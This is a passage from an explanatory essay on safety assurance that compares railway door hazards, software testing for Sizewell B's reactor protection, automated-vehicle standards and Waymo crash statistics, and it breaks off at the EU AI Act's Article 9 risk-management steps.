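This record would support a target of 10⁻⁷, but it is far too short to support 10⁻⁹, which would take about three billion hours. The regulation does not specify how much experience makes a system "proven". The comparison would also be weaker if the new trains were much more crowded, with passengers leaning on the doors.

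For an explicit estimate, the company decides that an open door would typically kill one person, so the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. Its 100 trains run 500,000 hours a year between them, which allows

$$500{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.05 \text{ failures per year},$$

or one every 20 years. But each train has 16 doors. If the manufacturer has shown a rate of 10⁻⁷ for each door, and the doors fail independently, the rate per train is 1.6×10⁻⁶ and the fleet can expect 0.8 failures a year. The result depends on whether the safety function is "keep this door closed" or "keep all the doors closed", and the company makes that choice before anyone calculates anything.

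The company can use a looser target if something outside the door control system would prevent the accident. Suppose a separate lock holds the door in 99 out of 100 control failures. The control system could then fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour, because

$$10^{-5} \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}.$$

This is valid only if whatever causes the control failure does not also release the lock.

### When every part complies

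Suppose the door control and the separate lock both take the train's speed from the same wheel sensor. On slippery rails, a braked wheel can stop turning while the train is still sliding. The sensor then reads zero, and both systems release the door. This hazard comes from the combination, so it can exist even if the controls, the lock and the sensor each comply with their own codes.

The codes route could easily miss this. A proposer who uses a code may limit the search for hazards to checking that the code is relevant and listing departures from it, and the shared sensor is not a departure from any code. If codes control all the hazards, the whole process can consist of only this limited search, the records and the independent assessment.

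The European Commission addresses the problem mainly by assigning responsibility:

- However narrowly the proposer defines its system, it must also manage the risks of fitting that system into the railway as a whole.
- Companies on either side of an interface have to identify the shared hazards together, with the proposer coordinating.
- The assessor must be competent to judge whether the parts work together safely.
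- Anyone who finds a safety measure inadequate must tell the proposer, who informs the company using it. That company has to warn others affected, including users of the same measure in other systems that it knows about.
- If the proposer discovers a new hazard while demonstrating compliance, it must record the hazard and assess the risk again.

These duties give a competent assessor good reason to ask where the door systems get their speed signal. But they don't provide a method for finding such combinations, and other parts of the regulation make a second review less likely. A national safety authority cannot demand further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Once one assessor's report has supported the acceptance of a system, another assessor may not question that report when assessing the same system.

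The European Commission wanted a common method partly because differences between countries had hindered the opening of the railway market, and repeated assessment costs money. The method protects earlier reports from reassessment only if the proposer shows that the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A door system accepted for a dry country would therefore need to be reviewed again before it ran on lines covered in wet leaves, but someone has to recognise that wet leaves could affect the doors.

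The Department of Energy's analysts have an easier task because they can ask whether each ordinary hazard could start or worsen a release. They would then notice a compliant cable in the wrong place. People can be hurt on a railway in many different ways, so no single question covers them all. For the train door, the nearest equivalent would be to ask, even when every part is certified, which single failure or false reading could defeat two protections at once.

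## Software in British nuclear protection systems

The European railway rules treat design mistakes separately from random breakdowns, and every software fault is a design mistake. British nuclear regulators had to decide how to handle such faults when the designers of Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast, chose a computer-based emergency shutdown system. The regulators now ask for compliance with standards and, separately, for independent evidence about the finished system.

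### Why failure data do not transfer

A pump or an electrical relay can fail because it has corroded or worn out. Manufacturers sell such parts in large numbers, so engineers can count past failures and predict future ones. They can also fit a spare, since two parts rarely wear out at the same moment.

Software has no parts to wear out, and Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, trace its failures mainly to faults in the specification and the design. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, add that these failures are deterministic, so the same sequence of inputs makes the program fail every time. Each fault in effect corresponds to a set of possible inputs, and the program fails when conditions in the plant produce one of them.

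A safety case needs the protection system's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not act when the plant needs it. For software, this probability depends on where the remaining faults are and how often real conditions trigger them. The locations of these faults are unknown because engineers would remove any they found.

Adding spare computers improves reliability much less than adding spare pumps, because four identical computers that read the same temperatures and pressures will hit the same software fault at the same time. Separately written programs are better, but Bishop and Povyakalo cite research showing that different versions tend to be defective in similar regions, for example because their programmers worked from the same flawed specification.

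### Production excellence and confidence-building

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, divides the case for such a system into two "legs". The first is "production excellence", which has three elements:

- The developers thoroughly apply current accepted standards for safety software.
- They work under a modern quality management system.
- They test every function of the system, with people who did not specify or design it checking the result.

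Compliance with a particular standard is not mandatory, but it greatly helps the case, provided that the operator justifies each departure.

The second leg is "confidence-building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. The team examines the code without running it (static analysis) and reviews the design process and the tests. For the most critical systems, engineers also translate the machine code back into a form that they can compare with the specification, to check for unwanted code. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a reactor safety system should run under test on site before active commissioning.

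The results of the second leg can undermine the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is sensible because a process that let many faults through has probably let through others that the team missed.

A strong leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. A British operator that has complied with every software standard still has to do the independent checks, whereas the operator of an American plant could stop analysing floods once the plant met the 1975 Standard Review Plan.

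### From integrity levels to numbers

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, and the standard associates more demanding development techniques with higher levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in constant use |
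|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

ONR uses these levels to decide what an operator may claim. It sorts nuclear systems into three classes, with class 1 the most important to safety:

| Class | Techniques expected | Claim accepted initially | Lowest claim if the assessment supports it |
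|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

ONR converts compliance into a number, but cautiously. The initial claim is always at the weakest end of the range for the techniques used. An operator that applies the SIL 2 techniques can claim 10⁻² at first, although the SIL 2 range extends to 10⁻³. To claim more, it has to make a stronger case in both legs.

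The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to any single computer-based safety system. ONR presents it as a judgement about current techniques and accepts that better ones might justify a lower figure. An operator that claims no better than 0.3 for a system does not have to follow the two-legged procedure. However, ONR limits the combined claim for several minor systems in one accident sequence to about 0.1. Otherwise, an operator could multiply five claims of 0.3 to get about 0.002 without having properly examined any of the systems.

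### Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two protection systems. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would cover the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). According to a parliamentary answer from October 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

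ONR gives the requirement for the two systems together as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, typically made up as follows:

$$\underbrace{10^{-3}}_{\text{primary}} \times \underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{secondary}} = 10^{-7}.$$

The computer thus had the less demanding target. For the rare faults that only the primary system covers, the probability that protection fails is 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁷, which can be reasonable if those faults are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a fault that occurs once in ten years and defeats both systems with probability 10⁻⁷ leads to an accident 10⁻⁸ times per year. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 years and is covered only by the primary system leads to accidents at the same rate.

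The multiplication requires the two systems to fail independently. If every demand that defeated the secondary system also defeated the primary, the combined figure would be 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high. Even a little doubt about independence matters. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the systems are independent and assumes complete overlap otherwise. The probability of failure is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.1\times10^{-6},$$

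eleven times the requirement, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, address the same problem for pairs of software systems, starting from the assessor's own probability that the pair is no worse than independent.

The argument for independence at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone can demonstrate independence between two complex computer systems. It normally expects a simple hardware system where the requirement is stricter than 10⁻⁴, and it treats two computer-based systems as a special case that needs its own examination of common causes of failure.

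Westinghouse supplied the primary system's software, and Nuclear Electric conducted its own extensive reviews. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers the static analysis, which was done after the software had been written. The final version also underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim of 10⁻³ failures per demand with the 99% confidence that the regulator recommended.

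### How many tests are enough

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If the system fails on each demand with probability $p$, the chance that it survives $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$. The testers want this chance to be no more than one minus the confidence $C$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For small $p$ and 99% confidence, this is about $4.6/p$:

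| Claim | Failure-free demands at 50% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 69 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,932 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 69,315 | 460,515 |

The 5,000 demands at Sizewell B therefore support a failure probability of about 9.2×10⁻⁴, just below the claimed 10⁻³. Supporting 10⁻⁴ would have taken about nine times as many demands. The 99% confidence means that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ or worse would pass all 4,603 tests at most 1% of the time, not that the claim has a 99% chance of being true.

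The confidence level greatly affects the failure probability that a set of tests can support. ONR wants 95 to 99% confidence for judging the system itself, but the plant's risk analysis usually uses best estimates at 50%. The same 46,050 successful tests support 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and about 1.5×10⁻⁵ at 50%, so readers of a safety case could easily think the two figures describe different systems.

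If a test fails, the engineers have to correct the software and restart the testing from zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different program.

For systems in constant use, the formula uses hours instead of demands, and testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the strictest targets. Habli and colleagues say that tests before release can demonstrate a failure rate of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, whereas the most critical aircraft software corresponds to 10⁻⁹. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing to this level would take a billion hours, or 114,155 years.

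### What the tests assume

The calculation depends on conditions that IEC 61508 and ONR state in similar terms. EDF Energy (2024), which now runs Sizewell B, includes them in slides on statistical testing:

1. The test demands occur in the same proportions as real ones. This requires an "operational profile", a model of which events will call on the system and how often.
2. The tests are independent, so no test affects the result of another.
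3. The testers detect every failure, which requires a reliable way to tell a right response from a wrong one.

Reactor protection meets these conditions unusually well. Operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so every test can start from the same state. The correct response is also easy to specify, because the system should shut the reactor down in every simulated accident. A system that always shut the reactor down would also pass, so engineers have to assess false alarms separately. The possible demands are much harder to list for a learned component in a car or an AI model.

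The first condition is the hardest to satisfy even here. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of 3,000 failure-free tests covering five kinds of demand. The testers expect the rarest kind to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six tests. If the expected mix of demands is right, the tests support a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand at 95% confidence.

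Now suppose that this kind actually makes up 10.2% of demands. Six successes cannot rule out a failure probability of 39% on such demands, since a system that bad would still pass all six about 5% of the time. The upper limit for the whole system becomes

$$0.102 \times 0.39 \approx 0.04,$$

which is 40 times the original figure, although nothing about the software has changed. Another 300 tests of the rarest kind would reduce this to about 0.0022. Adding 300 tests of every kind, half as many again in total, would keep the limit at 10⁻³ even with the wrong profile. Extra tests of rare demands are therefore good value, but they only help if someone has thought of the demand.

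Testers may also have to work with less than the full system. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset, the hardware for only one component was available for statistical tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) show how to combine tests of separate components without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a system has three computers, each running different software, and fails if any two of them fail. In the worst case, two of the programs share a fault that makes them fail on exactly the same inputs. Testing either program could reveal that fault, so the tests of both can be added together. If each program passes 2,303 tests, the total of 4,606 supports a system failure probability of at most 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. A conventional hardware calculation would multiply the components' failure probabilities and give a far lower probability of system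 failure.

### The gap between a good process and a failure rate

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, all then at the University of York, object to relying on standards compliance for what tests cannot show. Software standards mostly prescribe a development process. A developer that has followed the process can show that it worked carefully, but the safety case makes a claim about how often the product fails. They describe a "large inductive gap" between the evidence of careful work and this claim. The gap is inductive because the evidence makes the claim more likely without guaranteeing it.

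The standards partly support this objection. DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, stated that developing software to one of its levels did not imply a failure rate. IEC 61508 puts failure rates and techniques under the same four levels, which makes it easy to assume that the techniques produce the rates. Habli and colleagues quote Felix Redmill's view that the choice of techniques for each level was a value judgement. They also quote John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

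In their alternative, the developer argues directly in the safety case that the software meets each safety requirement, using tests and analysis chosen for that requirement. Process evidence serves only to show why a reader should trust the tests. Under a prescriptive standard, the level assigned to the software determines how rigorous the development process must be. Under their approach, an activity needs more rigour if the argument relies heavily on its results, so a developer could test one critical function more and do less elsewhere.

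Habli and colleagues give the example of an air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely, with a required figure of 2×10⁻⁸. The designers use two different software components as interlocks, which allows a less demanding target for each if the components are different enough. Tests and a formal analysis support the claim that each component works correctly, but they do not yield a failure rate, and Habli and colleagues accept that setting a precise target for each component is problematic. Someone still has to judge whether the confidence gained is enough for the required figure. The gap between the evidence and that figure is narrower, though, and a reviewer can see where the argument depends on judgment.

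There is a good case for prescriptive standards. Product evidence is worth little if the process was careless. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes the assessment of an instrument whose maker had not controlled versions properly. The assessors doubted even promising test results because they could not tell whether the results applied to the version being sold. Standards also contain design rules, such as separating critical systems from less critical ones, that limit the damage when something fails and keep designs simple enough to analyse. Habli and colleagues accept much of this and want process evidence in the safety case too.

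The objection undermines the practice of inferring a failure rate from a certificate, though standards still have plenty of value. ONR's table partly retains this practice, since compliance with SIL 2 techniques still leads to an initial claim of 10⁻². ONR makes this less risky by treating the numbers cautiously and requiring independent checks.

### Combining three kinds of evidence

Adelard, a London safety consultancy, has a scheme for using both sorts of evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, developed it with the French power company EDF for a European research project, and distinguish three strategies:

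- **Rule-based:** show that the developers complied with accepted standards.
- **Goal-based:** show that the system has the behaviour and properties that the plant needs.
- **Risk-informed:** look for ways in which the system could behave unsafely, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The example used to illustrate the scheme is a single computer that must maintain a safe condition in a plant. The safety case claims that the specification is adequate to maintain the condition and that the software implements the specification correctly. All three kinds of evidence can support either claim.

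For the specification, the rule-based evidence might be that its writers identified all the relevant documents, used a suitable notation and had an independent team verify the result. Bishop and colleagues note that this evidence would typically not cover the plant condition at all. A writer could follow every rule and still specify the wrong temperature. The goal-based evidence covers the plant condition directly, for instance through a check of a model of the specification against a model of the plant. The risk-informed evidence covers what the computer might do without being asked, or might fail to do. The specification deserves this attention because, in experience with highly reliable computer systems, specification defects cause a significant share of failures.

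The argument for the second claim uses the structure of the software. The operating system runs in fixed cycles, reading the sensors, running the safety program and sending out the results. Events in the plant cannot interrupt it or change the order of these steps. If the developers can show this, they can verify the operating system and the safety program separately, which is often the only feasible way to prove anything about the whole system. A design standard that favours such simple structures would therefore make the goal-based argument easier.

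The scheme is primarily goal-based, with compliance as supporting evidence. It doesn't specify how much each kind of evidence should count, and Bishop and colleagues leave the exact form of the safety case to negotiation between the parties. An operator and a regulator could still disagree about whether strong compliance makes up for limited testing.

Guerra and Sheridan, also of Adelard, argue from their own assessments that compliance alone is not enough for less critical systems, with claims of around 10⁻¹ or 10⁻². When a plant replaces old equipment with a digital version, its staff may see little need to write down requirements, because the new device is supposed to do the same job. It seldom does so exactly, and a standard requires them to document how it connects to the rest of the plant. Compliance is often harder to show for an instrument that has been on sale for 20 years. The maker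 may have lost the development records, or followed good practice that no longer meets current standards, so the assessors rely more on tests, code analysis and records of faults in use.

Neither approach gives enough assurance for some components, such as an ordinary office computer running Windows. Adelard has a method for these components, which it uses when the claimed probability of failure is no lower than about 10⁻¹ per demand. The assessors ask how the component could fail, including by responding too slowly, and what hazard would follow. They then check whether other protections would deal with the failure, and recommend design changes or new procedures if they would not.

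## Automated road vehicles

An automated driving system drives for long periods without a human driver. It has to choose between many actions in situations that nobody can fully list, whereas a reactor's protection system only has to shut the reactor down. It can also hurt people even when every part works as its designers intended. Car makers deal with faulty electronics mainly under ISO 26262, and with working systems that misjudge a scene under ISO 21448. A safety case can rely heavily on compliance for electronic faults, but for misjudged scenes it needs an argument that the residual risk is low enough.

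### Broken parts and misjudged scenes

Under ISO 26262, engineers pair each way that an electronic function could go wrong with the situations in which this would matter. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, explain that the engineers then rate each pair on three scales:

- severity, or how badly the accident could injure people
- exposure, or how often the vehicle is in that situation
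- controllability, or how easily the people involved could still avoid the accident.

The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. If the ratings are low enough, ordinary quality management is enough. Otherwise engineers write a safety goal, such as "the steering must not turn by itself", and follow the design and test methods that the standard prescribes for that level. ISO 26262 suggests limits on the rate of random hardware failures, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D, but gives no figure for the total risk from a vehicle.

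This works reasonably well for a function that helps a human driver. Warg and colleagues accept that the relevant situations are then limited, because the driver expects the function to do only a few things.

ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a system that has no fault. Suppose an automatic emergency brake detects a pedestrian ahead while a heavy truck is close behind. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but may cause the truck to hit the car, even if the brake meets its specification. Developers look for conditions that lead to such outcomes, then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. They also have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because ISO 21448 does not set a figure.

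### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the vehicle's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

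The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the designers had added to keep it from overreacting to false alarms. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone.

No electronic part had failed, so better compliance with ISO 26262 would probably not have saved her. The rules on automated driving didn't help either, because they required very little. Federal guidance on safety self-assessments was voluntary, and Arizona did not make companies demonstrate the safety of a test vehicle that had an operator on board. A company could have accurately written "meets all applicable requirements" in its safety case without giving any reason to think the risk was acceptable.

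Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down a company's automated driving programme. In the other, a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### Exposure depends on the driver

Warg and colleagues argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 does not suit an automated driving system, even for hazards caused by faults. Several of them worked for companies developing such systems, including Zenuity and Volvo, and the others worked for a Swedish research institute.

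Their most interesting objection concerns exposure. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. With a human driver this is a hazard, since the driver expects stronger brakes, and engineers can estimate from traffic statistics how often drivers need them. An automated system that knows about the fault can slow down and leave more room. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ is

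$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car whose healthy brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared can stop from 72 km/h in 25 metres, ignoring reaction time. With a fault that halves this deceleration, it needs 50 metres, but if it slows to 51 km/h it can again stop in 25. How often the car needs its full brakes therefore depends partly on the design, and using that frequency as an input to the analysis of the same design risks a circular argument.

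The integrity levels also work poorly for complex systems. Engineers can divide a safety goal at level A among thousands of software elements, each of which inherits level A. If 1,000 elements each caused a dangerous failure once in a billion hours (an invented figure), the vehicle would have one every million hours, even though every element complied. Warg and colleagues say the standard's writers assumed simpler designs and did not intend this result.

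### A budget for collisions

Warg and colleagues propose starting from the harm instead. The developer sets a limit on how often each class of consequence may occur, such as light injuries or deaths. It then sorts every conceivable incident into types, and gives each type a maximum frequency. If $f_{j,k}$ is the frequency with which incident type $k$ leads to consequence $j$, the budget has to satisfy

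$$\sum_{k} f_{j,k} < f_j^{\text{acceptable}} \quad \text{for every consequence } j.$$

The numbers in the following example are invented and are per million hours of driving. Below 10 km/h, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist cause light injuries and 30% cause serious ones. At higher speeds, 30% cause light injuries, 50% cause serious injuries and 20% are fatal. Collisions with other vehicles cause light injuries in 60% of cases, serious injuries in 10%, deaths in 0.5% and no injuries in the rest.

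| Incident type | Allowed frequency | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Hits pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hits another vehicle | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | 6.55 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| **Limit** | | 8 | 2 | 0.10 |

This budget exceeds the limits for serious injuries and deaths. If the company cuts the allowance for faster collisions with pedestrians and cyclists from 0.5 to 0.3, serious injuries fall to 1.95 and deaths to 0.09, which brings the budget within every limit. The new allowance becomes a safety goal. Demonstrating with 95% confidence that the goal is met would take about 10 million hours of driving without such a collision, according to the zero-failure calculation used for reactor software.

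The result also depends on the injury shares. If 30% of the faster collisions were fatal, rather than 20%, deaths would rise to 0.12 and exceed the limit again. Warg and colleagues think research and national accident databases can supply good figures for these shares.

The budget has the advantage of covering all causes. A broken sensor, a software mistake and a misread pedestrian all count against it, so a developer could replace the separate hazard analyses of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with one. The developer can also show completeness more easily, by defining the incident types so that every collision falls into one of them.

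A complete list of collisions is much easier to write than a complete list of their causes. Uber's engineers could have included "hits a pedestrian" in a risk budget and still overlooked people who cross outside a crosswalk. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the difficulty moves to the design stage, where engineers still have to study scenarios. They also don't say what the risk limits should be, and they regard "safe enough" as an open and partly political question.

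A limit on total deaths can also hide an unfair distribution. Warg and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would accept a low total if the budget assigned all the deaths to children because children were harder to avoid.

A component could also meet its allowance and still be worse than it needs to be. In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI Components*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues (2021) propose two kinds of criterion, each with its own supporting argument. One is a quantitative target for the component's failures, and the other is that developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Suppose a pedestrian detector uses two-thirds of its allowance, but a cheap change to its training data would halve its errors. The detector meets the target, but under the second criterion the company should still make the change.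 The second criterion also gives some protection if the failure estimate came from unrepresentative test drives.

### Standards without a risk figure

Two newer standards deal more directly with automated driving and AI. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It has long lists of hazards, mistakes and kinds of evidence, and a company must address each item in its safety case or explain why it was left out. A company that complies has therefore written a thorough argument, which an independent assessor can check. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including their training data and monitoring after release.

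Neither standard sets an acceptable accident rate for the vehicle. Compliance is useful evidence that developers looked for problems systematically, but the company still has to choose and defend a risk limit.

United Nations rules combine a safety argument with prescribed tests. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The manufacturer has to document its analysis of faults and of hazards without faults, and the approval authority audits this and also tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. In the original version, one requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. Provided that the movement was visible for long enough, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision exceeds

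$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. For a difference of 10 metres per second this is about 1.2 seconds. A test of this kind is easy to repeat and hard to argue with, but it covers only a manoeuvre that the regulators thought of. The audit is meant to deal with the rest.

The UN's later text on automated driving systems in general centres on a safety case, with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Its standard is a competent and careful human driver, which is hard to compare with crash data.

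### The crash record of Waymo

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the most published evidence. Teoh and colleagues, who are not from Waymo, compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in a preprint that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in July 2026. They have submitted it to a journal.

Companies running automated vehicles on American roads had to report any physical contact to the federal government until June 2025, when it raised the threshold. Their reports included scrapes that a human driver would not report. To make a fair comparison with human drivers, three researchers read the descriptions in these reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded motorways and compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police reports covering 222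 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo vehicle hits a car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Car hits a Waymo vehicle from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
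| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

The overall result is strong because even the top of its interval is well below 1, the value that would mean equal rates. But the intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all include 1, so this study does not show that Waymo's vehicles are safer for these groups.

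About half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody on board, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the empty vehicles' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the occupied vehicles' crashes.

Waymo's own, more recent figures, in *Safety Impact*, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five urban areas. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. Waymo's researchers also wrote the earlier, peer-reviewed comparisons behind the method, which covered 7.1 and 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026), which compares types of crash but not crash rates, notes that the largest reduction at 56.7 million miles was in collisions between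 vehicles at intersections.

The larger record has enough data to be informative about people outside the vehicle. Waymo counts 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark rate would give 93, and 9 with cyclists, where it would give 65. If the benchmark is treated as exact, so that the only uncertainty is chance, the 95% intervals for the reduction are roughly 84 to 97% for pedestrians and 74 to 94% for cyclists. The main remaining uncertainty is therefore the accuracy of the benchmark.

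### What the human benchmark includes

Many drivers don't report crashes, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, assuming that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% without any correction, so underreporting doesn't explain the result.

The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction, but Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the streets where its vehicles drive most, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because dense city streets are more dangerous. However, measured against the lower benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco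 rate of 0.67 would be a 47% reduction, not 90%. This comparison is rough because the two sources count injuries differently, but it suggests that the evidence for a reduction is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. In this study, which Waymo helped write, newer cars therefore account for very little of the difference.

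The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this legitimate for measuring the effect on real traffic, but they stress that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a service "safe". Comparing crash rates with this benchmark also does not directly test whether a vehicle meets the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate.

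### Deaths and new software

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. That sounds reassuring, but human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have expected

$$0.022 \times 50 = 1.1$$

fatal crashes, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-1.1}$, about one in three. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. About 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough to show a rate below the human one.

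Waymo's 271-million-mile record includes at least one fatal crash. A local newspaper article, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. The chance of having one or fewer would be under 2%, but the chance of having two or fewer would be about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash could therefore change the conclusion, whoever caused it. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately.

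Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and its percentages imply about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction is roughly 85 to 99%. The count leaves out crashes for which Waymo has not obtained a police report, but three more serious or fatal crashes would lower the estimated reduction only to about 90%.

These miles also come from many versions of the software. If a robotaxi company restarted its count after every update, as British nuclear engineers do after correcting a fault, it would never collect enough miles to draw any conclusions about serious injuries. To combine miles across versions, it has to assume that each version is at least about as safe as the last. Waymo makes each release decision beforehand, in its safety case, and later uses the crash record to check whether its methods work.

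Even that later check is impossible for most other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and few publish useful mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate.

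## The European Union's AI Act: presumed conformity and residual risk

The European Union's AI Act combines both ways of closing a hazard. A company that provides a "high-risk" AI system must judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the company follows certain standards, the authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements those standards cover. High-risk systems include those that choose job applicants, assess creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Cars are mostly outside these rules because vehicle-approval law covers them.

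### Judging the residual risk

Article 9 obliges the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.
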